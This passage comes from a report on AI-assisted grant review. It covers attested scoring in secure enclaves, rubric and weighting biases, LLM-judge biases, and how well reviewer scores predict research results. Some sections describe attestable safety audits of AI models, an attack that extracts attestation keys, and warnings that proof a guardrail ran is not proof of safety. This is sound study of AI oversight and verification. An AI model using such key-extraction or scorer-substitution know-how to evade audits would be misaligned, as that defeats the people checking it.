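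A public log would at least preserve the date of the late approval. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues recommend such logs for software on similar grounds. Logging leaves signed evidence that an auditor can find later, although it does not prevent a dishonest publisher from releasing bad code. The evidence deters cheating only if someone is likely to look for it.

The hardware also has weaknesses. SecurityWeek reported that researchers had found a way to extract cryptographic keys from Intel's and AMD's trusted execution environments by placing a device between the processor and the memory. An attacker can also extract attestation keys this way and could use them to run AI work outside the protected hardware. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a funder has if it runs its own servers.

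A funder may also struggle to get attestation for the model it wants. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that none of the four large vendors it examined offers attestation through its ordinary commercial interface. Running a downloadable model on rented secure hardware is probably easier.

### The same idea in AI safety testing

Bicakci's design extends *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), which used enclaves to test AI models for safety. The developer loads an encrypted model and the auditor loads encrypted test questions and code, so neither has to reveal its material to the other. The enclave runs the tests and publishes a signed record that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions. People who later use the model through an enclave receive proof that it is the model that got that result.

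Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small downloadable model from Meta. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, against $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics processor. Most of the extra cost arose because their enclaves could not use graphics processors.

Newer hardware has removed that obstacle. In November 2026 Trask and colleagues reported running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite against private safety tests in an enclave with a graphics processor, at less than 5% computing overhead. The outside auditors still had to trust Google, because some of its code remained closed to inspection and its own services signed and verified the attestation report for a test of its own model. The auditors knew about the closed code and accepted the arrangement. This is a milder form of the problem of a funder keeping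 its own manifest.

Unlike a safety test, where the auditor chooses the questions, a grant competition takes its input from applicants who want a high score.

The question of validity is the same in both. In one of the tests that Schnabl and colleagues ran, the model in the enclave correctly answered 51.4% of the questions on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of academic knowledge. The record proves that figure, but how much a model knows does not establish whether it is dangerous. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* that proof that a safety filter ran should not be "interpreted or advertised as proof of safety".

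Funders could still borrow the last step of the protocol. If a funder tested its scorer for bias inside an enclave, each applicant's record could include proof that the tested scorer was the one that scored the proposal. This would prevent the funder from testing a careful scorer and then using a cheaper one. But applicants would need to see the test to judge how much weight to give a good result.

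## How does a rubric come to favour one style of proposal?

A rubric can reward a way of writing even when the funder didn't intend it to, as few do. The cause may be the proxies used in its criteria, the evidence that is easiest to count, how the marks are added up, the wording of each criterion, or the tendencies of the model that applies it. Most of these problems predate language models, and the best evidence from real competitions concerns human reviewers.

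### Feasibility and the head start

Reviewers judge feasibility by proxies such as preliminary data, an established partnership or a similar project the team has finished. These are real evidence that a team can deliver, but they cost money to produce, so teams that have won grants before tend to have more of them.

*AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) describes two researchers who study AI-driven news systems. One wants to work on a language with few speakers, which has no established dataset, no agreed measure of success and no partner in the news industry. The other works on English and already has data, measures and early results. A panel could reasonably call the English project more feasible. If panels keep doing so, the lack of earlier research on the smaller language will keep it poorly studied.

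Trattner and LaRosa cite a 2018 study by Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt that suggests how large a head start can be. It compared early-career applicants in the Netherlands who fell just above a funding cut-off with those just below it. Their review scores were nearly identical, so the two groups were probably about equally good. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners collected more than twice as much further funding as the narrow losers, partly because the losers applied less often. The study did not find that research done with the first grant explained the later advantage, so having won a grant seemed to be an asset in itself. It did not look at feasibility scores separately, but a rubric that gives points for a funding record would make that advantage part of the score.

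Some criteria explicitly include a proxy for quality. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* reproduces the scale that the Swedish Medical Research Council used in 1994, on which "difficult-to-access material" could earn the top mark for methodology. A rare collection of tissue samples may well improve a study, but the applicant may have access to it simply because they work at the hospital that owns it.

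Trattner and LaRosa propose small preparation grants so that a team with a good question and no data can collect some. Funders would judge these grants by how much uncertainty they resolve. The two also think the problem could grow, because panels may rely more on preliminary data and existing partnerships as AI makes polished prose less informative.

### Mentioning everything

It is much easier to check whether a proposal contains a risk plan than whether its central argument is sound. People who want consistent scores therefore tend to break a broad quality into items that have visible evidence in the text, each usually with a maximum mark.

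The maximum score for each check affects what is worth writing. Suppose a funder splits "method" into ten checks worth one point each and allows ten pages. One team spends a page on each check and gets ten points. Another spends seven pages showing that its experiment can distinguish between two rival theories, and satisfies three more checks in the remaining three pages. It gets four points, because seven excellent pages on one check score no higher than one adequate page. Brief mentions may also score higher than they should if the scorer credits intentions without evidence, as SAGE tended to do.

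*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) shows how much countable criteria can affect a total score. Three university students of Korean language and literature scored 30 argumentative essays, six by school students and 24 by four language models, on a 100-point rubric with 16 criteria. The models averaged 71.79 points and the school students 53.44, a gap of 18.35. Spelling and a suitably formal register accounted for 8.19 points of the gap, or 44.7%. The models got full marks for spelling in all 72 ratings. The school students did best on creativity of content, averaging 4.44 points against 0.56 to 2.78 for the models, and on natural phrasing.

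The readers agreed fairly well on the totals but poorly on creativity and natural phrasing. A funder might drop such criteria to make its rubric more reliable, but here that would have removed the only ones on which the school students led or tied. The sample is tiny, and the readers had helped to write the rubric and were guessing who wrote each essay as they scored it. The models also led on content and organisation, so formal polish accounts for less than half of the gap.

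Making a rubric clearer does not necessarily solve this. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics' wording made model judges agree more with one another, but not more with people.

### Adding up the marks

In a weighted sum, points gained on one criterion make up for points lost on another at a fixed rate. Under the weights that ranked proposal B above proposal A, a point for method is worth 0.30 and a point for clarity 0.15, so two extra points for clarity make up for one lost on method. The rate is the same whether the method mark falls from 5 to 4 because of a small weakness or from 2 to 1 because the method cannot work. As a result, the earlier proposal with an unworkable method, called C here, ranked above A.

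One alternative is to multiply the marks, with each weight as a power:

score = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × …

| Proposal | Importance | Method | Feasibility | Clarity | Weighted sum | Weighted product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.65 | 3.44 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.10 | 4.01 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3.80 | 3.09 |

Multiplying the marks puts C below A. It also widens B's lead over A from 0.45 to 0.57, because any low mark, including A's 2 for feasibility, sharply reduces the product. A funder that likes bold but uneven proposals would do better to require a minimum mark for method, which removes C and leaves A's score unchanged.

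The official weights can also be a poor guide to what decides the ranking. A criterion affects the order only if proposals get different marks on it. Suppose importance has a weight of 0.3 and clarity 0.15, but nearly every applicant addresses an important problem, so the marks for importance have a standard deviation of only 0.3, while those for clarity have a standard deviation of 1. Multiplying each standard deviation by its weight gives 0.09 for importance and 0.15 for clarity, so clarity moves the totals more despite having half the weight. Automated scorers may be especially prone to this because they use so little of the scale. If a model gives almost every proposal a 4 for importance but its other marks vary widely with the prose, the ranking will depend mostly on the prose.

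A high total score can also hide failure on the criteria that matter most. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese test of medical advice from language models, cites a study that used 184 weighted criteria written by clinicians and found that models most often failed the criteria with the highest weights.

### The wording of a criterion

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether a verdict could be predicted from the criterion's text alone. They used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by doctors. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, judged whether answers from four other models met each criterion. The researchers then trained a separate program to predict those verdicts without seeing the answers. Its balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

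An innocent explanation is that some criteria are harder to meet than others, and their wording may show which. To test this, the researchers had another model rewrite the criteria to demand the opposite, and kept the answers the same. The verdicts should then have reversed. They did for 16.8% of the answers from one model and 32.2% of those from another. In most of the remaining cases, the judge failed the answer both times. Some of these double fails may be correct, since an answer that never mentions a dose fails whether the criterion demands the right dose or the wrong one.

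A further test kept the criterion the same and replaced an answer that met it with one that broke it. The verdict changed in the right direction in only 37.7% of 493 pairs, and in the wrong direction in 17.8%. The judge was a small model from 2024, and a current leading model would almost certainly do better. But a funder whose confidentiality rules limit it to models it can run itself may still use a small one.

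Hisada and colleagues found a smaller effect. They machine-translated 79 HealthBench consultations into Japanese, and doctors then adapted the text to Japanese healthcare. The researchers graded the same answers against both versions. Where a criterion had changed, 17.7% of the verdicts flipped, compared with 7.3% when they graded the same criterion again. Many of the changes were substantive, such as a different emergency number. Where the only change was a fresh translation, 10.7% flipped, which is not far above the 7.3% from regrading alone. The 18 models tested also ranked in much the same order under both versions.

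A criterion favours one style of proposal when its wording suits some proposals better than others. Wording that makes the criterion harder for everyone does not change the ranking. One HealthBench criterion, for example, penalises a false statement about the ingredients of a cough syrup. If the translators had replaced the syrup with a Japanese product and changed nothing else, the criterion would have penalised a true statement. Similarly, a criterion written for laboratory science might mark down a historian's proposal for having no control group.

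*Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) describes a possible case in the scoring of published research. ChatGPT-4o mini gave relatively higher scores to theoretical biology than to clinical studies with patients. Biologists may state more explicitly what is original in their work, while clinical researchers often emphasise robustness and benefits to society. If so, clinical studies would earn points on only two of the three qualities in the rubric. The comparison used average scores for whole departments, so it can't show whether the model was biased. The paper also cites a study in which non-neutral prompts biased a model's scores towards one research paradigm.

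### The model's own tastes

A model's scores may also depend on features that are not in the rubric. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* compared several models' scores with those of Swedish experts. The highest rank correlation, 0.33, came from Gemma 3 27B when it was given only titles and summaries. A summary contains little of the method, so the model's scores presumably reflected topics or phrases that experts tend to like.

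*LLM-REVal* (2025) found that model reviewers preferred research papers written by models to papers written by people. The study then had a model polish the human papers, and their scores rose with the share of the text it had polished. Polishing should leave the research unchanged, so this is fairly good evidence that the reviewers favour machine prose, although a rewrite can also fix an unclear explanation. The machine-written papers had a more varied vocabulary and longer words, but they were shorter. Bagaria and colleagues list a preference for wordy answers among the known biases of model judges, so the effect of length may depend on the task.

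Evidence from grant proposals is more reassuring but narrower. *FundingClaw* (2026) describes a system that writes proposals, including applications to China's national science foundation. Three models each wrote proposals, and three model judges scored them all. The judges ranked them similarly, and none systematically favoured its own model's work. Experienced applicants and reviewers also agreed closely with the automatic judge on most criteria. Since machines had written all the proposals, the test could not have detected a preference for machine prose over human prose.

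A scorer's preference for machine-written prose would matter more if machine-written proposals also differed in substance, and some evidence suggests that they do. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026) measured how far the abstracts of US grant proposals differed in meaning from those funded the year before. Grants with heavy use of language models were less distinctive than grants with light use, by about five percentile points at the National Science Foundation and four at the NIH, after allowing for who the investigators were. Rewriting abstracts with a model barely changed their distinctiveness, so the prose was probably not the cause. Researchers may use models more for conventional projects, or using models may make their projects more conventional. In either case, a scorer that favoured machine prose would also push funding slightly towards conventional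 work.

### Broad words at the Gates Foundation

Human reviewers can reward a style even when they don't know who wrote the proposal. Kolev, Fuentes-Medel and Murray (2019), in *Is Blinded Review Enough?*, studied 6,794 anonymous proposals that US researchers sent to a Gates Foundation programme on global health between 2008 and 2017. The 132 reviewers worked independently, and each read a batch that averaged more than 100 proposals. A reviewer could give one proposal a top rating and up to five others a second-level rating, and the rest counted as zero. The foundation gave $100,000 to each of 635 proposals.

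Women's proposals scored lower, even though the reviewers could not see who wrote them. These proposals were about 15% less likely to get a second-level rating and 20% less likely to get a top one. Applicants' topics, publication records and earlier applications explained little of this gap.

Word choice explained much more of the gap between men's and women's scores. The researchers classed 500 common words as broad if they appeared at similar rates across the programme's ten topics, and as narrow if they clustered in a few. Women used fewer broad words and more narrow ones, and the narrow words tended to go with lower scores. To avoid circular reasoning, the researchers used only men's proposals to work out which words went with high scores. Once they allowed for word choice, the gap shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant.

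The researchers then looked at the later work of 500 of the funded applicants and found that the broad wording reviewers liked did not predict better work. Their estimates imply that an increase of one standard deviation in such wording went with about 12% fewer papers in top journals and 20% fewer NIH grants, with no clear difference in the total number of papers. The reading level of the text, measured in years of schooling, had no detectable effect on scores, but applicants who wrote at a higher level published more afterwards.

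The negative figures among winners could arise even if broad wording were harmless, because applicants whose wording helped them win may have needed fewer other strengths. In a wider group of 1,163 proposals that at least one reviewer had supported, funded or not, broad wording was still associated with fewer NIH grants but not with fewer papers. Kolev and colleagues call the effect on later results neutral to negative, which seems fair.

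The same researchers compared applications to the Gates Foundation and the NIH in *Gender Differences in Scientific Communication and Their Impact on Grant Funding Decisions* (2020). Men's and women's writing differed in similar ways at both funders, but these differences had "starkly differing impacts" on who got funded. How much a style helps therefore depends on the funder's review process as well as the text.

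### The penalty for novelty

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment inside a real competition for research on endocrine disease at a US medical school. The school received 150 proposals of about six pages each. The researchers randomly assigned 15 of them to each of 142 evaluators, which produced 2,130 scores. The evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them. They gave each proposal a single score from 1 to 10 for its impact on disease care, patients or research.

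To measure novelty, a professional librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical subject headings, about 12 on average. Twelve headings form 66 pairs. A proposal counted as more novel if it had more pairs whose two headings had never appeared together in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers.

The most novel proposal scored an estimated 2.67 points lower than the least novel one, after allowing for the topic, the author's publications and citations, and features such as the number of references. This is a large effect, slightly more than the standard deviation of all the scores (2.6). The estimate uses only 689 of the scores, because the researchers had full details only for applicants from the host university. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals, while among the least novel, a little more novelty raised the score.

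Evaluators also gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field, with a difference of about one point between the closest and the most distant proposals. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because experts notice more faults.

The evaluators were asked only about impact, so the penalty did not depend on a separate criterion for feasibility. The study could not rule out that highly novel projects do have lower expected results. Even if they do, a funder looking for rare breakthroughs might want to accept a lower average. An automated scorer trained on the judgments of panels like this one, or checked only against them, would probably reproduce the penalty. The "la Caixa" screen, which would have removed an unusual winner, may have reproduced it.

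### When style carries information

Not every effect of style is an error. In *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science*, Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) counted 139 promotional words, such as "unique" and "revolutionary", in funded and rejected proposals. Their main sample was 13,520 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder. They also used 3,210 applications from one US university to the NIH and the National Science Foundation.

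About one word in a hundred in the applications was promotional. At the Danish foundation, an increase of one percentage point was associated with 46% higher odds of funding, after controlling for the applicant's record and other features of the text. *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success*, a companion study of more than 11,000 biomedical applications, reports a possible increase in the odds of over 50%.

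Proposals with more promotional words also tended to be more innovative. Peng and colleagues measured a proposal's innovation by how unusual the combinations of journals in its reference list were. Each extra percentage point of promotional words was associated with an innovation score 1.4 points higher, against a median of about 8. Funded projects whose proposals used more promotional language also tended to produce papers in journals with more citations per paper.

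This does not show that reviewers used promotional words to identify innovative work. If they had, innovative proposals should have been funded more often, but in the same data the innovation score had no significant link with funding. The later results are also hard to interpret, because journal editors may respond to promotional language too, and *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations* suggests that it may attract citations.

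Peng and colleagues replaced the promotional words with neutral synonyms, and a program that rates the tone of scientific text then rated most of the proposals as less positive. This shows that the words sound positive, but not whether they affect reviewers' scores, because reviewers did not score the altered versions.

To decide whether a feature of style deserves points, a funder needs to know whether it still predicts merit once content is held fixed. In a simple model,

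merit = a × content + b × feature + error

If b is zero, the feature adds nothing to what the content already shows, even if it correlates with merit overall. If bold language predicts good work only because it accompanies new ideas, for example, the funder should score the ideas and ignore the language. Otherwise, the funder will underrate good applicants who write modestly.

| Feature | Link with reviewers' decisions | Link with later results |
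|---|---|---|
| Broad words that reviewers liked (Gates Foundation) | Higher scores | None or negative |
| Higher reading level (Gates Foundation) | None | More papers |
| Promotional words (Novo Nordisk Foundation) | More funding | Higher-impact journals, slightly more papers |
| Unusual combinations of subject headings (medical school) | Lower scores for the most novel fifth | Not measured |

The broad words appear to fail this test. The promotional words pass a weak version of it, because each extra percentage point of them predicted about one more paper whether or not the researchers allowed for innovation. The version is weak because a reference list captures only a small part of a proposal's content, so proposals could still differ in much of what they said.

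Rewriting a proposal without changing the project controls for content more tightly. *LLM-REVal* did roughly this. The method shows whether a scorer reacts to style, but judging whether it should requires the projects' later results. The answer may also change over time, because clear prose is weaker evidence of an applicant's careful thinking when a language model has written it.

### The NIH framework of 2025

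The NIH has tried to limit the influence of reputation by changing what its reviewers score. They used to give separate marks, from 1 to 9, for significance, investigators, innovation, approach and environment. For most research grants with deadlines from 25 January 2025, they give one mark for the importance of the research and another for its rigour and feasibility. They no longer score the investigators or their institution, but judge only whether the expertise and resources are sufficient for the project, and explain any gap.

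This replaces a scale with a threshold. A capable team at a modest university no longer gets a lower mark than a famous team at a rich one, provided both can do the work. But reviewers still know who applied and consider expertise and resources when they give the overall impact score, so reputation can still affect the result. Preliminary data can still earn points under rigour and feasibility.

It is not yet clear whether the NIH's framework has changed who gets funded, but the Gates Foundation's experience suggests that its effect may be limited. The foundation went further and hid applicants' names, yet its reviewers still gave higher scores to applicants who had published more of their work in top journals. Those applicants may have had better ideas. The reviewers also responded to broad wording, which the NIH's framework does not address.

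A funder could go further than the NIH and grade all of feasibility as pass or fail. If A's 2 counts as a pass and the other weights rise in proportion, A wins by 4.20 to 3.80. But the total would no longer distinguish a project that will probably work from one that only might.

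## Do proposal scores predict the work that follows?

A proposal score is useful to a funder if it helps predict how the funded work will turn out. Agreement with human reviewers, the usual check on an automated scorer, does not test this. Whether the reviewers' own scores predict results is a separate, older question. Agreement and prediction are easy to confuse, because a claim that a model "performs as well as reviewers" could mean that its scores match theirs or that it predicts results as well as they do.

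### How closely do machines agree with reviewers?

Thelwall and colleagues took the prompts for their UKRI experiment from the criteria that UKRI publishes for applicants and reviewers. The data on the 2,267 applications included outside reviewers' scores and preliminary marks from 0 to 10 by funding panel members. The panel members marked only applications that the reviewers had scored highly enough to be shortlisted.

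Gemma 3 27B did best of the six models. Its ranking correlated at 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores and at 0.17 with the panel members' average scores. Pairs of reviewers correlated at only 0.24, but that can't be compared directly with the model's 0.26, because an average is less noisy than a single reviewer's score and so easier to match. If three reviewers correlate with one another at 0.24, an equally good fourth reviewer should correlate with their average at about 0.34. A fairer comparison uses single reviewers and single panel members throughout.

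| Call | Two reviewers | Gemma and one reviewer | Two panel members | Gemma and one panel member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering, first | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Engineering, second | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Social science, first | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Social science, second | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| **Average** | **0.24** | **0.19** | **0.38** | **0.14** |

The model came close to a human reviewer in the first social science call but fell well short in the second engineering call. It was much weaker than panel members in all four calls. Panel members may agree more because they read many applications and use the scale more consistently. They had also seen the reviewers' scores and comments before scoring, so part of their 0.38 agreement probably comes from shared information.

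Thelwall and colleagues also reported that someone using Gemma's scores to pick the better of two proposals would be correct 57 to 61% of the time, depending on the call, compared with 50% for guessing. This assumes that the reviewers' average correctly identifies the better proposal.

These figures probably understate what a machine can do. All six models were small and well behind the best models of late 2026, and within the Gemma family the smallest version did much worse than the largest. The models also saw only two sections, covering vision and approach, while the human reviewers could also judge the team, budget and ethics.

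### Less text, more agreement

*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* tested language models on 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994. Gemma's scores had a correlation of 0.33 with the experts' scores when it read only titles and summaries, and 0.24 when it read the full text. Of the four other models tested both ways, three also did worse with the full text and one did equally well.

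Adding the main text did not improve the models' predictions, as it should have if they were judging the quality of the argument. One explanation is that small models handle long documents badly and miss the main point among the details. Another is that the models respond mainly to topics and phrases, which the summary already contains and the main text only dilutes. The differences could also be due to chance, since they were not statistically significant with 142 applications. The researchers call the predictions "pattern-based guesses" because the models did about as well without the main text.

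The models' scores also correlated more with one another (0.34 on average) than with the experts' scores (0.22), so the models had some scoring tendencies in common that the experts did not share. When two expert panels scored the same proposal, their scores correlated at 0.62, but that figure comes from only 26 proposals, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.81. The experts may also have used background knowledge about the applicants, whose personal details the researchers had removed from the text.

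### Stronger models

A more capable model showed closer agreement in a different kind of competition. In *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities*, Ding, Thomson and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on proposals to the Spallation Neutron Source, a US laboratory that awards time on its instruments. The model compared every pair of proposals in a cycle and picked a winner from each. A cycle with 50 proposals has 1,225 pairs, far too many for human reviewers to compare, but each comparison cost the researchers only about half a cent.

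A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turned these results into a ranking. It gives each proposal a strength s and assumes that

probability that i beats j = sᵢ ÷ (sᵢ + sⱼ)

The program then finds the strengths that best fit all the wins and losses. The correlation between this ranking and the human one varied from 0.2 to 0.8 across cycles and was often around 0.6.

This agreement is much higher than in the UKRI experiment, but the stronger model may not be the main reason. The proposals were only two pages long and came from narrow fields, and the model compared them directly with each other. The method also inflated the agreement somewhat, because the researchers used the model's ranking to break ties in the human scores and the human scores to break ties in the model's ranking.

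Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a test on more than 200 applications to the funder's 2025–26 competition. The AI system was about as good as generalist reviewers at identifying the proposals that won funding, and it cost roughly $200, compared with $3,000 for the usual process. The benchmark was the funder's own choice of winners, so this test also measured agreement.

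Public tests of the best current models are scarce because most countries keep proposals confidential. *FundingClaw* used newer models as judges, so it had to generate its own proposals. It compared the judge's average marks on each criterion with those of human experts, which does not show whether they preferred the same proposals. UKRI's planned retrospective trial could provide better evidence.

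### From agreement to prediction

Even a precise figure for agreement says little about prediction. Suppose a machine's scores correlate with reviewers' scores at a = 0.26, and the reviewers' scores correlate with later results at b = 0.30. If the machine knows nothing about the results beyond what it shares with the reviewers, its own correlation with results is a × b, or about 0.08. But the two figures do not force that answer. The machine's correlation with results can lie anywhere in the range

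ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

which here runs from −0.84 to almost 1. A machine that disagrees with reviewers might be missing what they see, or it might be seeing something that they miss. Only the results can settle which.

The best evidence on human scores comes from the NIH. In 2015 two economists published an analysis of 137,215 research grants that the agency funded between 1980 and 2008. They linked each grant to the papers that acknowledged it, the citations to those papers and any resulting patents. The NIH gives applications a percentile score, the percentage of applications that scored as well or better, so lower scores are better.

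A proposal score one standard deviation worse, about 10 percentile points, was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer papers. It was also associated with 22% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1%, so the panels seemed to have some ability to identify exceptional work.

The economists also checked whether reviewers were simply rewarding strong CVs. Among grants that the same committee had reviewed in the same year, the drop in citations was 20%. Adjusting for applicants' publication records reduced it to 15%, and adjusting further for career stage, earlier grants and institution barely changed it. About a quarter of the link with citations could therefore have come from the CV alone, and the rest suggests that reviewers learned something from the proposal.

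Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Among these, the percentile score explained about 1% of the variance in citations. A grant picked from the more-cited half had a better score than one picked from the less-cited half only 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

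The two analyses have closely matching figures, even though they sound contradictory. In the 2015 study, before any adjustments, a score one standard deviation worse went with 19% fewer citations, or about 54 fewer for the average grant, which had 291. Fang and colleagues found a loss of 9.6 citations per percentile point. One standard deviation in their narrower sample is 5.6 points, so the loss is again about 54. Citations per grant have a standard deviation of nearly 600, so a difference of 54 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09. Squaring that shows that scores account for roughly 1% of the variance in citations.

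The disagreement is therefore mostly about what the scores are for. An agency funding thousands of grants gains a lot if the better-scored ones average 54 more citations, but a panel choosing between two good proposals learns almost nothing from a gap of a few points. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could save effort by identifying the top 20% of proposals and leaving the choice among them to a lottery or the agency's priorities.

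They also suspected that timing explained part of the correlation. Newer papers tend to collect more citations than older ones did, and competition for grants has become tougher, so recent grants tend to have both better scores and more citations. But the link between scores and citations was about as strong within the same committee and year as in the full data, which largely answers this objection.

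### The missing results of rejected proposals

Both analyses cover only projects that the NIH funded, which makes any score look less useful than it is. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, give an example from pilot training. Scores on a selection test correlated at 0.64 with success in the training, but at only 0.18 among the 13% of candidates with the highest scores. The correlation was lower in this group because the candidates' scores were so similar that other differences mattered more.

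Statisticians call this restricted range, and a simple calculation can correct for it. Suppose that scores and results correlate at 0.15 among funded projects, and that scores in the full pool of applications are twice as spread out. The steps are as follows:

1. Measure scores and results in units of their standard deviation among the funded projects. One extra unit of score then goes with 0.15 extra units of result.
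2. Among funded projects, the score explains 0.15² = 0.0225 of the variance in results. Everything else accounts for the remaining 0.9775.
3. In the full pool, the standard deviation of the scores is 2. The score now contributes (0.15 × 2)² = 0.09 to the variance, while everything else still contributes 0.9775, for a total of 1.0675.
4. The correlation in the full pool is 0.15 × 2 ÷ √1.0675, or about 0.29.

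If r is the correlation among funded projects and u is the spread of the full pool divided by the spread of the funded projects, the general formula is

corrected correlation = ru ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Dunbar and Linn (1991), in *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*, set out the two assumptions behind adjusting for range restriction. The relationship between score and result must follow a straight line across the whole pool, and the scatter around that line must be the same at every score.

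The NIH data suggest that the first assumption, a linear relationship, fails. If every application had a percentile score, the scores would be spread evenly from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of about 29. Using that figure, the correction formula raises the correlation from 0.09 to about 0.41 in the sample used by Fang and colleagues, but gives only about 0.25 in the wider 2015 sample. The two results would match if the relationship were linear. They differ because it is steeper among the very best scores, as the economists found. The correlation across all applications is probably higher than 0.09, but the formula can't establish how much higher.

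Restricted range also complicates comparisons between machines and people. Dunbar and Linn give an example with two measures, one of which is used to decide who gets in. That measure is the better predictor of performance in the full pool. The table shows how each measure correlates with performance among those selected.

| Share selected | Measure used to select | Other measure |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.50 | 0.45 |
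| Top 70% | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Top 50% | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Top 30% | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Top 10% | 0.23 | 0.31 |

Selection narrows the range of the first measure more than that of the second, so the better predictor soon looks like the worse one. A funder would have the same problem if it compared an automated scorer with its own past panels using only funded projects. Because the panels selected those projects, their scores would look less predictive than they are.

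Ding and colleagues checked whether, among proposals that had won instrument time, those ranked higher had led to more publications. On their measure, a ranking unrelated to publications would score about 0.5. For one instrument the human ranking scored 0.47 and the model's 0.48, and for another they scored 0.51 and 0.54. The researchers conclude that the model is no worse than the reviewers, which is true of these figures, but neither ranking did noticeably better than chance. They expected the comparison to favour the human ranking, because it had determined which proposals went ahead. Dunbar and Linn's example suggests that this selection instead works against the human ranking, so the reviewers may have predicted publications better than their scores indicate.

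No formula can correct for changes that a funder makes after the review. Lindner and Nakamura, who worked at the NIH's review centre, examined 39,337 applications from 2007 and 2008. The agency funded 17% of them. About 15% of the funded applications would have missed out if the agency had strictly followed the order of scores. Staff had chosen these because they looked promising. Staff also often negotiated changes to successful applicants' plans before releasing the money, and cut budgets and timetables most for the proposals with the worst scores. A poor score in the data may therefore belong to a plan that the agency improved after the review.

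### Forty-three ideas put into practice

A study avoids most of these problems by carrying out ideas regardless of their scores. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did this for research on language models in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They took ideas from an earlier experiment in which experts had rated proposals by human researchers and by an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model. They randomly assigned these ideas to 43 experienced researchers, 19 of whom received a human idea and 24 an AI one. The researchers, who did not know the source of their idea, spent an average of 103 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper on the results. Another group of 58 experts, also unaware of the source, reviewed the papers and code.

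The table shows the average ratings, from 1 to 10, before and after the work.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Machine ideas, before | Machine ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The machine ideas started ahead on every measure but finished behind. Their ratings fell significantly further on all four measures, but their final deficit was not statistically significant when each idea counted once, so the study does not show that they were worse. A funder relying on the initial ratings would have favoured the machine ideas without getting better results.

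The reviewers' comments help explain the fall. When they had only the idea, reviewers often assumed that the method would work and judged how interesting it would be if it did. Once they had the results, they looked at performance, weak comparisons with earlier methods and how much computation the method needed, which they had mostly overlooked before.

Some machine ideas had also gained credit for impractical plans. Six called for human judges, such as native speakers of several languages, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. For one of these ideas, a reviewer had singled out the use of native speakers as a possible major contribution. Another machine idea relied on a dataset that did not exist. Leaving out the six ideas did not change the main result, so the impractical plans explain only a small part of the fall.

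Within each group, the first ratings did little to predict the second, which is the more worrying result for a funder. For the overall score, the rank correlation was 0.12 among human ideas and −0.09 among machine ideas. For excitement among machine ideas, it was −0.39. Restricted range probably doesn't explain this, because the researchers had not picked the ideas by score. But with so few ideas, each correlation could easily be off by 0.4 in either direction, and both sets of ratings contained the usual noise between reviewers. The ideas were also small projects on how to prompt language models. A full grant proposal contains more evidence, including who will do the work, so its score might be more predictive.

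Si and colleagues suggest training models on the outcomes of past research to estimate how well an idea will work. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) tries this with 11,488 pairs of ideas from published AI research. For each pair, the model predicted which idea would score higher on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing methods. Training raised a small model's accuracy from 20% to 77%. The starting accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the gain may have come from learning to answer in the right form.

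This differs from training on reviewers' scores, as the "la Caixa" Foundation does, because the model learns from actual outcomes and need not reproduce the reviewers' preferences. The task was easier than judging proposals in one respect, because the descriptions came from papers written after the results were known and may have hinted at them. Few other fields have an agreed benchmark, so a funder that wanted to train such a model would first have to decide what counts as success.

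### Are papers and citations a fair test?

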